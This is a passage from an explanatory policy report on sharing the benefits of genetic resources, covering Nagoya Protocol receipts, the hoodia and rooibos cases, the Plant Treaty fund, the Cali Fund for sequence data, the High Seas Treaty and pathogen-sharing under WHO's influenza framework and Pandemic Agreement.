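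India supplied about two-thirds of the total. Down To Earth's *Centre releases insights from first national report on Nagoya Protocol* calls the Indian report difficult to follow, but Khan Global Studies' figures fit the dollar total. Approvals by the national authority brought in 2.16 billion rupees, and state and territorial bodies another 520 million. Of the national money, 1.4 billion rupees, or about 65%, had gone on to those entitled to a share. Divya's case shows that Indian companies have to pay too, and neither count separates domestic payers from foreign ones. India's $35 million is therefore a poor measure of the transfer from rich countries to poor ones that developing countries had hoped for in 1992.

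Most of the payments were also small sums paid early. Access fees and advance payments were the most common kind, received by 22 members, followed by research funding and scholarships. Only about a dozen members reported any milestone payments, royalties or licence fees.

### What compliance costs

Large companies spend far more on following these rules than they pay out under them, according to the lawyers Van Vooren and Gevrenova. More than 100 countries have their own access laws, and a company that works with thousands of samples has to trace each one and find out which law applies. The two lawyers estimate that this costs a single large company several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year, and a few companies more than $10 million. One company at the top of that range would spend more in a year than all the reporting countries combined received.

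Covington bases these estimates on its own practice and provides no company names or accounts that would let anyone check them. The firm earns money from the complexity it describes, and its clients have an interest in replacing national contracts with a simpler system. The paper also concludes that companies are trying to comply. That may be true of Covington's clients, but a company that ignores the rules is unlikely to hire a law firm to help it follow them. Still, the comparison would hold even if the estimates were several times too high, because a handful of companies spending a few million dollars each would together exceed $6.2 million.

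Running a benefit-sharing scheme also costs governments money. The administrator of Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on running it between 2020 and May 2025, about 16% of all the benefit-sharing money that Brazil reported. That figure excludes the cost of the officials who draft the rules, review applications and inspect companies. In a country that receives less than $100,000 in total, one official's salary could easily exceed what the scheme brings in.

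### Hoodia and rooibos

South Africa has had two long disputes over plants that indigenous people knew about first. One led to a famous agreement but very little money, while the other led to regular payments.

The San, hunter-gatherer peoples of southern Africa, traditionally chewed the stems of hoodia, a spiny succulent, to hold off hunger and thirst on long hunts. South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body, isolated the substance that suppresses appetite and patented its use in the mid-1990s. The CSIR licensed the patent to Phytopharm, a small British company, which brought in the American drug company Pfizer in 1998. A weight-loss drug with few side effects could have earned billions of dollars.

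Nobody had consulted the San. When journalists reported the story in 2001, Phytopharm's chief executive said he had believed that the people who used the plant had died out, but about 100,000 San were living in southern Africa. South Africa had no benefit-sharing law yet, and the Nagoya Protocol would not be adopted for another nine years. The San had little to rely on except the Convention's principles, a good lawyer and the CSIR's embarrassment.

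That was enough to get a contract. In March 2003 the CSIR agreed to give the San 8% of the milestone payments it received and 6% of its royalties. The agreement did not cover the companies' own earnings. If the CSIR's royalty had been 5% of sales, for instance, the San would have received 0.3% of sales, or $300,000 on sales of $100 million.

Pfizer gave up its rights in 2003. Unilever, the consumer-goods company, took over the following year and planned to put hoodia in diet products, but stopped in 2008 over doubts about whether it was safe and worked. Because the expected sales never came, the San received no royalties, only milestone payments worth less than $100,000. Meanwhile, other traders sold hoodia pills online, mostly without paying the San.

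Rooibos was already a successful crop in 2010, when the South African San Council asked for a share of the income from the tea. The council argued that the industry had grown out of knowledge of the plant held by the San and the Khoi, a related people who were historically herders. Rooibos producers disputed this. A 2014 study for the government found no evidence to contradict the claim, and after several more years of talks the two sides signed an agreement in November 2019.

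Under the agreement, processors pay a levy of 1.5% of the price farmers get for their rooibos, and the San and Khoi councils share the money equally. The first annual payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand (roughly $700,000), several times the total ever paid out from hoodia.

The levy's design and the processors' location explain the difference, rather than the percentages, since 1.5% of a farm price is modest. The levy applies to a product that people already buy, and it is due on the whole crop, so nobody has to prove whose ancestors' knowledge is behind a particular packet of tea. The processors are in South Africa, where the government can withhold a permit from a company that refuses to share benefits. It could not have done that to Unilever's laboratories in Europe.

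### Why the receipts are so low

Missing laws are part of the reason many countries have reported no money. Only 66 members told the CBD Secretariat that they had all the measures they needed, and 44 more had some. A country without an access law cannot issue permits, and under the EU's rules its material is free to use. But even among the 65 countries that Covington counted as having laws, 43 reported no money or left the question blank.

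Some of those laws are recent, and products take time to develop. In several countries, companies have obtained permits for commercial work that has not yet reached the market. The Protocol is now 12 years old, about as long as it takes to develop a drug, so royalties could still rise. Costa Rica's experience is a reason not to wait for drugs, however. The country told the Secretariat that its commercial agreements of the 1990s focused on pharmaceuticals and brought no significant benefits. It said it has worked more with cosmetics, herbal medicines and food supplements in the last decade because these reach the market sooner. That may help explain why Costa Rica now ranks second in the table.

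Most research on genetic resources produces nothing to sell. Most of the permits governments reported were for non-commercial work, and only 17 members had issued both commercial and non-commercial permits. Even a promising plant can fail commercially, as Hoodia did despite a patent, the involvement of two of the world's largest companies and centuries of human use. A provider country may have to permit hundreds of projects before one pays a royalty, so a contract that depends on royalties will usually pay nothing even if everybody keeps to it.

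Companies can also avoid the rules without breaking them. Michael Halewood, a researcher at the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, says in *Researchers caution that biodiversity benefit-sharing needs a radically new approach* (2023) that this is easy to do by getting material from unregulated sources. The many such sources include countries that do not require consent, collections made before 2014, and species that grow on both sides of a border. Several provider countries have also made exceptions. France exempts domesticated species and the model organisms that laboratories commonly use, and Costa Rica does not require consent for collections of uncertain origin from before April 2007. Companies can also avoid the rules by using gene sequences from public databases, which are the subject of a separate fund.

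Halewood also blames rules that try to regulate every act of access and use. High transaction costs can stop a deal that both sides want. If the shrub might bring the provider country $30,000 but the company must spend $50,000 on lawyers to get access to it, the company will study something else, and the country will get neither the money nor the research. Peru asks for 15% of net sales for products based on traditional knowledge. It told the Secretariat that users find the rate too high and that this may have made agreements difficult to negotiate.

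Evasion is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody knows how many users have never applied for a permit. Some certainly occurs, as the German breaches and the Brazilian fine suggest. But even if users had evaded nine out of every ten payments, full compliance on the current terms would have raised only about $62 million a year. That is a very small part of the $200 billion a year that governments agreed in 2022 to raise for biodiversity by 2030, the target with which Van Vooren and Gevrenova compare the receipts.

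The evidence suggests a shortage of deals that generate payments more than it suggests widespread theft. Few samples lead to a profitable product, and a user who sees that one might can lawfully get similar material elsewhere. Better inspections would still be worthwhile, if only to settle suspicions of cheating.

### Deterred research, and benefits other than money

Permit rules fall most heavily on people with no profits to share. A botanist who wants to sequence 40 species of fern from four countries may need four consents and four contracts, in different languages, for a project that will never make money. According to the CBD Secretariat, researchers regularly complain to governments that the rules for non-commercial work are neither simple nor consistent, and users report outdated information on the register and slow or unclear answers from the authorities. The German federal government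 (Bundesregierung) also noted that people in Germany who tried to get access legally still had great difficulty finding out what they had to do.

Some provider countries accept the criticism. Costa Rica has found that most of its applications are for non-commercial research and need more flexible treatment, and its legislature is considering a bill to require consent only for commercial access. Malaysia lets researchers sign a declaration that they have no commercial purpose instead of negotiating a full contract. Eighty-one members say they have created conditions to encourage research useful for conservation, for example by simplifying access, although some of them meant only that they do not regulate access.

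It is harder to say how much research the permits have prevented. Projects abandoned at the planning stage leave no record, and the people who complain loudest may be the ones who went ahead. The growth in certificates since 2018 shows that many users do get permits, but not how many gave up or moved the work to a country with easier rules. Some loss of research is likely, since governments as well as scientists complain, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

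Defenders of the Protocol reply that most of its benefits are not monetary. Fifty-nine members reported non-monetary benefits, about twice as many as reported monetary ones. In Malawi, foreign partners trained researchers in genomic analysis, funded several PhD and master's students and gave them laptops. India attached training, technology transfer or joint research to 395 approvals. A sandalwood project in Ethiopia created more than 130 permanent jobs and paid for the electricity supply that gave a village pumped water around the clock.

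These benefits vary a great deal in value. The most common, reported by 56 members, was a share of information and research results, which sometimes means only a copy of a paper the scientists would have published anyway. A doctorate is worth much more, because the graduate can later run a laboratory at home and negotiate a better contract next time. The training is also useful even if no product is ever sold. Malawi keeps its trained scientists even if every sample they worked on turns out to be useless. The San had nothing to fall back on when Unilever dropped hoodia.

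Recognition also has some value. In the mid-1990s the CSIR could patent a use of hoodia without the San's consent, whereas a community can now sometimes refuse consent or be named in a contract. Van Vooren and Gevrenova think the system is a poor way to raise money, but they credit it with establishing that genetic resources are part of a country's natural heritage.

But indigenous communities have gained legal recognition faster than income. Of the 69 members that have such communities, 56 have measures requiring consent for the use of traditional knowledge, and only ten reported receiving money for it. Bhutan, one of the few to give details, received $35,539 and paid $29,096 of this directly to the community groups that had supplied the plants and the knowledge. In August 2026, IIFB's *Statement on behalf of the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity* (2026) expressed concern to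 governments reviewing the Protocol that progress had been only moderate.

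## Do common funds work better than separate contracts?

Separate contracts work especially badly for crops because a modern variety has so many ancestors. Veery, a wheat bred in Mexico, came from about 3,000 crosses involving 51 parent varieties from 26 countries. Under Nagoya-style contracts, its breeders might have needed permission from most of those countries, and nobody could have worked out what share of the seed sales each country had earned. With a common fund, breeders all draw on a shared stock, sign the same contract and pay into one account.

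### The Plant Treaty

Governments created a fund of this kind in November 2001, nine years before they adopted the Nagoya Protocol. They did this by adopting the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty) at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The treaty applies to a list of 35 food crops and 29 kinds of forage plant. The original list includes wheat, rice, maize and potatoes but not soybeans, groundnuts or tomatoes, because governments had to agree on every entry and some preferred to keep control of crops they thought valuable. Members contributed the public collections they controlled, and the international gene banks, which supply most of the samples, contributed theirs.

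A breeder who wants a sample accepts a standard contract, which the treaty's governing body adopted in 2006. Everyone gets the same terms, so there is nothing to negotiate. The breeder may use the sample for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture, but may not use it to make drugs or industrial chemicals, or patent it in the form received. Any payment goes to the fund, which gives the gene bank little reason to pursue it, so the contract lets FAO bring a claim on the fund's behalf.

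Whether the breeder owes anything depends on whether others can use the new variety for further breeding. A patent usually stops rivals from doing so. A plant breeder's right, the usual protection in Europe, stops them from selling copies but lets them use the variety to breed new ones. Under the 2006 contract, a company that closes its variety to further breeding owes 1.1% of sales, after deducting 30% from the sales figure.

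Suppose a company crosses its own maize with a line from a gene bank, patents the result and sells $10 million of seed in a year. It deducts 30% and pays 1.1% of the remaining $7 million, or $77,000. If it had left the variety open to other breeders, the contract would have encouraged but not required payment. The company could instead have chosen to pay 0.5% on all its maize seed sales, including varieties with no gene-bank ancestor. If those sales totaled $40 million, it would owe $200,000, so it has little reason to choose that option.

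The formula sensibly exempts a company that leaves its variety open, because that company has put something back into the shared stock. As a result, the fund earns nothing from a large part of the seed trade even when everybody follows the rules. Breeding a variety takes about ten years, so the first payments were bound to be late. A company can also avoid signing the contract by breeding from its own collection or from varieties already on the market.

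The fund received its first substantial payment from a user in 2018, when the Dutch vegetable-seed company Nunhems paid $119,083. Donor governments have supplied nearly all the rest of the fund's income, which runs to tens of millions of dollars. Norway, for instance, pledged 0.1% of the value of its annual seed sales. The fund spends the money on projects for farmers in developing countries who conserve and use crop diversity. It has therefore worked mainly as a small aid programme, although governments designed it to collect from users.

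The treaty has done much better at exchanging seeds. Gene banks and breeders have sent out more than six million samples under the standard contract, and the treaty describes easy access as a major benefit. A public breeder in Kenya gets samples on the same terms as a multinational. Access also helped bring in the United States. The Senate never approved the Convention on Biological Diversity, but it approved the Plant Treaty in 2016, with support from the American seed trade. American companies stood to gain access to seeds, and most of them could avoid paying for it.

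Governments began trying to raise more money in 2013. Under the main proposal, a company would pay a subscription of a small percentage of its seed sales every year and could then use anything in the system without tracing which sample had gone into which variety. In return for the extra money, developing countries would add more crops to the system. The talks collapsed at the governing body's meeting in Rome in November 2019. The two sides still disagreed on the rates, but the harder dispute was over genetic data. Developing countries did not want to add crops if companies could use the genetic sequences without paying, and several countries with large seed industries refused to charge for them.

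The governing body reopened the talks in 2022 and aimed to finish them at its session in Lima in November 2025. Even after members agree on a package of this kind, it cannot raise money quickly, because an amendment to the crop list takes effect only after two-thirds of the members have ratified it, and a company that already holds the seeds it needs can put off subscribing.

### How sequence data bypass the contract

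Companies can use digital sequence information to avoid the Plant Treaty's contract, just as they can with a Nagoya contract. Suppose a gene bank sequences 5,000 lines of maize and publishes the data. A seed company compares the sequences, finds a variant that the drought-tolerant lines share, and edits it into its own maize. Because the company never orders seed, it never accepts the standard contract and owes nothing under the formula, even if it patents the result.

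The bypass is only partial, because breeders can rarely predict from a sequence how a plant will perform in a field, and traits that depend on hundreds of genes are hard to copy by editing. Breeders still order seeds in large numbers. But the data get more useful as sequencing and gene synthesis get cheaper, and a provider country cannot withhold sequences that are already public, even if it could refuse to supply the plant itself.

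Separate contracts would be nearly impossible to apply to these data. The main public databases let anyone download sequences for free, without registering. A researcher may compare a million sequences to find one useful enzyme, and it would make little sense to ask how much any one of them had contributed. Many records do not include the country the sample came from. Closing the databases would restore some control, but it would hurt researchers everywhere, including those in provider countries.

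In December 2022, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity therefore decided to charge users as a group. They set out the rules in *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a decision adopted at their conference in Cali, Colombia. According to the Third World Network, they adopted it at about 7:30 in the morning after an all-night session, shortly before the meeting had to be suspended because so many delegates had left.

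### The Cali Fund

The decision created the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Companies in sectors that benefit from sequence data are asked to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into it each year. The sectors include drugs, cosmetics, food supplements, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology, laboratory equipment, and information services such as AI. A company in one of these sectors owes nothing if it does not use the data directly or indirectly. Universities and public databases do not have to pay either.

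The rates apply to companies whose three-year averages exceed at least two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A start-up with $300 million from investors but no sales or profit exceeds only the asset threshold, so it would not be expected to contribute.

The two rates yield the same payment when a company's profit margin is 10%. The decision does not specify who chooses between them, but if the company does, it will presumably pick the cheaper one. A drug company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would pay $10 million on revenue or $20 million on profit. A seed company with the same revenue and $500 million in profit would pay $5 million on profit.

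This is a very different basis from the Plant Treaty's. The drug company would pay on all its business, including drugs developed without sequence data, and nobody would have to trace a product back to a sample. A low rate could therefore raise a lot. According to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), a preparatory document mentioned the possibility of raising $1 billion a year. At 0.1% of revenue, that would require contributions from companies with combined annual sales of $1 trillion.

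At least half of the money is meant to support needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities identify. It can go through governments or directly to institutions that the communities choose. This is a much firmer commitment than anything in the Nagoya Protocol, but it applies only "where appropriate" and subject to national law, which gives a reluctant government some room to limit it. The rest is for developing countries and countries in transition to market economies, to spend on conservation, research and the skills to use sequence data themselves.

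A UN trust-fund office holds the money. IDDRI, a Paris think tank, notes that some developing countries had asked to keep it outside the Global Environment Facility. Donors controlled the Facility, which had channeled the Convention's aid since the 1990s.

By 20 October 2026, the fund had received $7,085 in about 20 months. Its designers had hoped for about $1 billion a year. The British company Prozomix had paid $5,000, Belgium's E-BIOM $1,085 and Britain's TierraViva AI $1,000. Two other companies had pledged a total of $3,571. If the three companies paid at the suggested rates, they are probably too small to meet the thresholds, which would mean that all the money received came from companies that nobody expected to contribute.

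### Why companies have not paid

The decision states that users "should" contribute and invites governments to encourage them, but it does not require any company to pay. Mongabay's *We are walking a long path* (2024) attributes the voluntary wording to corporate lobbyists. A campaigner quoted in Scoop's *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed* accused rich countries of promoting private money for nature while blocking mandatory payments from companies that profit from genetic data. The two explanations are compatible, since companies usually lobby through governments.

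Juliette Landry of IDDRI told The Straits Times that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. The drug company in the example would pay $10 million a year into the fund and get the same access to the databases as rivals that paid nothing. Countries could remove that disadvantage by making all their companies pay, but Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said no country had a law to encourage contributions or was even discussing one.

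The drug industry attributes its reluctance to the fund's design. Guilherme Cintra, of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, said the mechanism overlaps with existing law and "relies on inaccurate assumptions about how data is used" in finding medicines. He denied that the low participation reflected a lack of commitment to biodiversity.

The complaint about overlap has some basis in the text of the decision. A company that pays gets a certificate exempting it from further payments for sequence data under the mechanism that year. But the decision doesn't change national access laws and only invites countries to align them with the mechanism. Mongabay points out that tropical countries could write fees for sequence data into their own laws. A company could then pay the Cali Fund in full and still be charged by a country whose plants it had never handled.

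Cintra's other point is harder to assess. Companies use sequence data in drug research, but a drug may depend on it heavily or hardly at all, and a charge on total revenue ignores the difference. Defenders of the fund can reply that a flat charge spares companies the cost of tracing individual samples. If the charge were 0.1% of revenue and half of it were excessive, a company would lose one dollar in every 2,000 of revenue to the overcharge.

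Companies have also asked for safeguards on how the fund will spend their money, according to Vishaish Uppal, a director at WWF-India. That is reasonable to ask of a new fund, but it does not explain why hardly any company has made even a small payment to test the system. A company that wanted to avoid paying would also have good reason to raise this concern. If better certificates and spending rules do not bring in money fairly soon, the objections were probably mainly about cost, and only an obligation will get companies to pay.

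### What changed in Yerevan

When the Convention's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, they needed the money more than they had in Cali. Developed countries had missed their target of providing $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, and delegates pointed to a 27% fall in environmental funding for 2026–30, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

The 2024 decision left several parts of the Cali Fund for this conference to finish. Power Shift Africa's *Biodiversity* recounts that sequence data were among the issues negotiators argued over until near the end. Carbon Brief reports that governments approved all the major texts. The conference president's draft on the fund, also titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* and issued by the Convention on Biological Diversity, would have postponed most of the unfinished work. Governments may have amended the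 draft before adopting a decision, so its terms are only a guide to the outcome.

| Issue | What the 2024 decision required of Yerevan | What the president's draft provided |
|---|---|---|
| Rates and thresholds | Establish them | Reaffirm the indicative rates and send a study of them to another committee |
| Formula for dividing the money | Adopt one | Adopt one in 2028, with a temporary formula until then |
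| Charging by product or service | Consider recommendations | Commission a study and ask for views |
| Certificates | No deadline | Issue them on a trial basis while a committee works out their legal effect |

The draft also set up a working group to develop the fund further and report to the next conference, in Ecuador in 2028. One question it put out for comment was what counts as "direct and indirect use" of sequence data. Without an answer, a company that wants to comply cannot be sure whether it owes anything, and a government that wanted to make payment compulsory would not know whom to charge.

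Under the temporary formula, the fund could start paying out only once it held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had in October. Of that, $75 million would go to developing countries and countries in transition. They would divide $15 million equally and $7.5 million according to income, with poorer countries getting more. They would divide the other $52.5 million according to an index of how much each country matters for biodiversity. Indigenous peoples and local communities would get the remaining $75 million, nine-tenths of it in developing countries.

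The minimum keeps the fund from spending more on administration than on grants, but early contributors would see no results, which would make it harder to attract others. According to the draft, Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the European Union financed the work of setting up the fund, although under the 2024 decision the fund was expected to cover its own operating costs.

The draft's payment rules would not oblige any company to contribute. The trial certificates are the most useful step, because they address the fear of paying twice. Their value depends on whether countries with their own access laws agree to honour them, but in the draft those countries were only asked what they would need in order to do so.

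Developing countries have reason to be careful about letting a certificate from a nearly empty fund cancel their right to charge for sequence data, because they would give up a small income for none. In Forest & Finance's *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, raised a more basic objection, warning that the mechanism must not become another way to take genetic resources from poorer countries without consent or a fair share of the benefits.

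### The High Seas Treaty

The High Seas Treaty, which governments adopted in June 2023, covers the international seabed and the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction. No country owns the organisms found there, so there is no provider country to give consent or sign a contract, and the benefits can only go into a pool.

Suppose a Norwegian research ship plans to collect sponges from an underwater mountain in the mid-Atlantic. Six months ahead, or as early as possible, the expedition must notify a central register, which issues an identifier for the material collected. Within a year of the expedition, the scientists must report where they have stored the samples and sequence data. The identifier is supposed to follow the material into databases, publications, patents and products, so if a company later sells a drug based on one of the sponges, there should be a record connecting the two.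 The Cali Fund has no equivalent, because its members chose a flat charge over tracing.

Governments make the first payments. Each developed country that has joined must pay into a special fund for benefit-sharing every year, contributing half as much as it owes towards the treaty's ordinary budget. It must pay even if no one has ever sold a product from the high seas, so the fund does not depend on commercial success or a company's goodwill.

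The members can later replace these contributions with another system, such as milestone payments, a percentage of product sales or a fee based on how much each country uses marine genetic resources. If they cannot reach consensus, three-quarters of those voting can decide, whereas under the Convention on Biological Diversity a few governments can hold up a decision. However, a country can postpone the new system for itself by up to four years.

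Old collections have caused less trouble under this treaty than under the Nagoya Protocol. The treaty covers new uses of samples and data collected before it took effect, unless a country opted out of that rule when it joined. Countries with large marine collections can use this exception, but they have to do so openly.

The treaty took effect on 17 January 2026, and its members must hold their first conference within a year. At that conference, they must get the treaty's institutions running, including the register and a 15-member committee on benefit-sharing. They must also adopt the budget, and developed countries can't calculate their payments until then because the payments are based on their shares of it. It is therefore too early to know whether researchers will report what they collect or whether governments will pay on time.

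The guaranteed money will also be modest. It depends on the cost of running the treaty, not on the value of what companies find, so a billion-dollar drug from the seabed would not increase it. An increase would require a later decision to charge for products or use, which the countries with the most active marine biotechnology have the strongest reasons to delay.

### Voluntary payment or pooling?

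Common funds have raised less money than separate contracts. Governments report about $6.2 million a year from contracts under national laws, far more than users have paid into either the Plant Treaty's fund or the Cali Fund. But much of that contract money comes from India, which can compel companies on its own territory to pay, so the comparison is largely between compulsory and voluntary payment.

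South Africa's rooibos levy helps to separate the effect of pooling payments from the effect of making them voluntary, because it is pooled like a common fund but compulsory. In its first year it raised about 100 times as much from one small industry as the Cali Fund had raised from the whole world by October 2026. This shows that pooled payments can bring in money when a government requires them, although a single levy inside one country cannot prove that a global one would work.

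The Cali Fund has therefore failed so far mostly because payment is voluntary. Landry argues that the small sum collected does not by itself show whether the mechanism has succeeded or failed. Her caution is fair to common funds in general but too generous to voluntary ones, because the reason she gives for companies' reluctance will still apply in 2028 unless governments change the incentives.

A legal obligation to pay would not be enough if companies could easily avoid triggering it. The Plant Treaty's payment is binding only on a company that has taken material from the system, used it in a product and then closed that product to other breeders, and companies can easily avoid at least one of those conditions. To make payment harder to avoid, the subscription proposal and the Cali Fund both moved towards payments set as a percentage of total sales.

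Some problems come from pooling itself and would remain even if every company had to pay. A charge on total sales treats a company that rarely uses genetic data the same as one that depends on them, so the company that rarely uses them will keep asking for an exemption. Once nobody traces products to their origin, governments also have to divide the money by a formula, and each will favour the one that suits it. Countries with many unique species want biodiversity to count most, while poor countries with few such species want the formula to include need. Contracts avoid the dispute over a formula because the provider of the sample gets the money.

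A single set of rules also needs agreement from nearly everyone. India could raise its own rates by changing its law, but the Plant Treaty's members spent six years on a reform without agreeing on it. The High Seas Treaty's three-quarters vote may shorten such delays.

The most serious drawback of pooling is that provider countries lose leverage. A country negotiating a separate contract can refuse access if it does not like the offer, but a country in a common fund has agreed in advance to let everyone use the resource and can only hope that the users will pay. Developing countries gave breeders access to the listed crops and then spent years asking for a better price. In 2019, their strongest remaining source of leverage was the crops they had kept off the list. Excluded countries would face the same problem if they joined an AI agreement before negotiating the size of the fund.

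## What do countries gain by withholding virus samples?

The best evidence that a poorer country can gain by refusing access comes from influenza. Early in 2007, Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). Four years later, governments adopted a framework under which flu companies pay about $28 million a year and promise to provide part of their vaccine output in a pandemic. The payments are more than four times what governments report receiving each year from users of all other genetic resources under their national access laws.

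### Indonesia's refusal

Since 1952, national laboratories had been sending flu viruses to a network that WHO coordinates. The network's reference laboratories track how the viruses are changing, choose the strains for each season's vaccine, and pass them to manufacturers for free. The countries that sent samples signed no contract and got nothing specific in return.

H5N1 made that arrangement hard to defend in Indonesia, which had more human deaths from the virus than any other country. An Australian company, CSL, developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that nobody had asked for permission. Under WHO guidance from 2005, laboratories were supposed to get permission before passing samples outside the network. Indonesia could not expect to afford the vaccine either. The world's factories could make only a few hundred million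 doses of flu vaccine a year, and rich governments had already reserved much of the output for a pandemic, so Indonesia would have had to wait behind countries that had never had a case.

Supari relied on the principle in the Convention on Biological Diversity that states control their own genetic resources. Critics replied that a dangerous virus threatens everyone, and that withholding samples could delay finding a strain that spread easily between people. They had a point, and Indonesia bore some of that risk itself, since foreign laboratories could no longer check whether existing drugs and trial vaccines still worked against the virus circulating there. Indonesia sent a few samples later in 2007 but held most of them back while governments negotiated.

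The 2009 swine flu pandemic showed that Indonesia had been right about who would get vaccine first. Rich countries bought nearly all the early supply. WHO eventually delivered 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, many of them after the worst of the pandemic had passed. Even the United States had to wait for doses from the manufacturer CSL, because Australia's government made the company fill domestic orders first.

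### What the influenza framework collects

Governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It is a WHO resolution rather than a treaty, but the contracts WHO signs with companies under it are legally binding.

One gain is a yearly payment from companies that make flu vaccines, drugs or tests and use the WHO network. These companies are expected to cover half of the network's running costs, which WHO put at about $56.5 million a year. They divide their half, about $28 million, roughly according to their flu sales. They have paid more than $300 million since 2012. Most of the money funds laboratories and disease surveillance in developing countries, and WHO keeps part in reserve for a pandemic.

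Like the payments under the High Seas Treaty, this one is due whether or not anyone invents anything. The companies also have a reason to pay that the drug firms ignoring the Cali Fund lack. Flu viruses change so fast that WHO revises its vaccine recommendations twice a year, and a manufacturer that let the network decay would soon be selling an outdated product. The arrangement's weakness is that it raises little money. The total depends on the cost of the network, so a company whose flu sales doubled would pay a larger share of the same $28 million.

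The other lever is a contract for the next pandemic. A vaccine or drug manufacturer that wants a potential pandemic flu virus from the network must first accept at least two of six commitments. The options are to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, make similar promises about antiviral drugs, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. WHO can accept vaccine shares between 5% and 20% to suit different companies.

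WHO has estimated the vaccine promised under these contracts at more than 400 million doses. H5N1 vaccines generally need two doses, so this would protect roughly 200 million people. That would be enough for health workers and some of the people most at risk in poorer countries, but not for the entire populations of those countries. Companies have also committed about 10 million courses of antiviral drugs.

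Nobody knows whether the doses would arrive. There has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so no company has yet had to hand over vaccine that its home government wanted. A contract between WHO and a manufacturer does not bind the government of the country where the factory is, and that government could block exports, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. The contracts also cover only companies that receive the physical virus, not those that work from its genetic sequence alone.

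Indonesia itself received no royalties and no guaranteed vaccine. Its refusal to share samples led, after four years, to a system for developing countries in general, but the payments under that system do arrive every year.

### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

The influenza framework did not cover COVID-19, and countries again queued for vaccines. Small island states shared samples and sequences promptly but were last in line. Speaking on their behalf, Barbados told negotiators that this was because of their low purchasing power and had nothing to do with need, according to *WHO*, a Third World Network report by Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026).

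WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 partly to prevent a third such queue. In a pandemic emergency, each "participating manufacturer" is to make 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as it produces them, donating at least half of that and offering the rest at affordable prices. A company that made 500 million doses would donate at least 50 million and reserve up to another 50 million. For lesser international health emergencies, which are much more common, the agreement requires only that the contracts include "options" for access, and it sets no percentage.

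WHO would get a fifth of the pandemic vaccine made by participating manufacturers, meaning those that sign a contract with it. The agreement does not settle what would make a manufacturer sign. If the companies that signed made half of the world's pandemic vaccine, WHO would get a tenth of the total supply.

Governments left that question to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and they cannot open the agreement for ratification until they finish the annex. They aimed to finish by May 2026. Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group, complained to the meeting that the draft at the end of April was 17 pages long, with 450 brackets and very little agreed text (KEI, 2026). On 22 May the World Health Assembly gave the negotiators another year.

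The talks have since improved somewhat. After a two-week round in November, the Brazilian ambassador who co-chairs them reported considerable progress on both access and benefit-sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments still aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The 20% promise won't bind anyone until the talks finish and enough countries ratify the agreement.

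### The African and European models

Two designs for the annex have been under consideration since July 2026, one from the African Group and one from the EU. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a report for Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, finds that they have more in common than the public argument suggests. Both would move physical samples through a laboratory network that WHO coordinates, attach a permanent identifier to each sample and its sequence, and include legally binding contracts with manufacturers. They differ on who keeps the data and when a user has to accept obligations.

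Under the African model, sequence data would stay in national or regional databases. A researcher would register once with a central hub, accept the terms and run the analysis on the hub's system. The system would return the results but not the raw sequences, unless the country allowed their release. Before getting access, a manufacturer would have to sign a contract with WHO promising to donate 10% of any resulting product and supply another 10% at cost. Critics, including the EU, fear that this would slow research in an emergency. In response, the African proposal cites a European genomics project that runs a similar system across 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks*).

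The EU's slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), start from the premise that countries already share pathogens through many channels and will continue to. Each provider country would choose one of three traffic-light colours. Under green, users would get the material with no benefit-sharing conditions. Under orange, they would have to commit to signing a contract later, and under red, they would have to sign one before getting the material.

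| | African model | EU model |
|---|---|---|
| Where sequence data are held | National and regional databases under each country's control | Any database WHO recognises, open or registered |
| What users can do with the data | Analyse them in place; download only if the country agrees | Download them, on terms that depend on the database |
| When a manufacturer signs | Before access | Before access, later or never, as the provider country chooses |
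| Sharing outside the system | The designers want to close parallel channels | Allowed, including through separate contracts |

In principle, a country that wants a contract can still require one under the EU model by choosing red. But if a virus has crossed a border and the neighbouring country chooses green, a company can get it there without promising anything. Choosing red is therefore most useful when a pathogen is found in only one country. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan find another gap in the orange option. Existing EU law lets users obtain dangerous pathogens quickly in an emergency and settle the contract afterwards, but it sets a deadline for doing so. The EU's proposal for the annex has no deadline and no penalty for a company that never signs.

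### The dispute over binding contracts

In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries submitted draft standard contracts and asked to start negotiating them. A few months earlier, the EU had proposed that contracts with manufacturers should be "both legally-binding and voluntarily concluded". Under that proposal, companies could choose whether to sign a contract but would be bound by any they signed.

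The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) that the annex cannot lawfully oblige states to share pathogens while letting companies choose whether to take part, because the Pandemic Agreement puts the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". The legal argument is fairly strong, but an annex can oblige only the states that join it, and a company takes on duties only if it signs a contract or a government imposes them.

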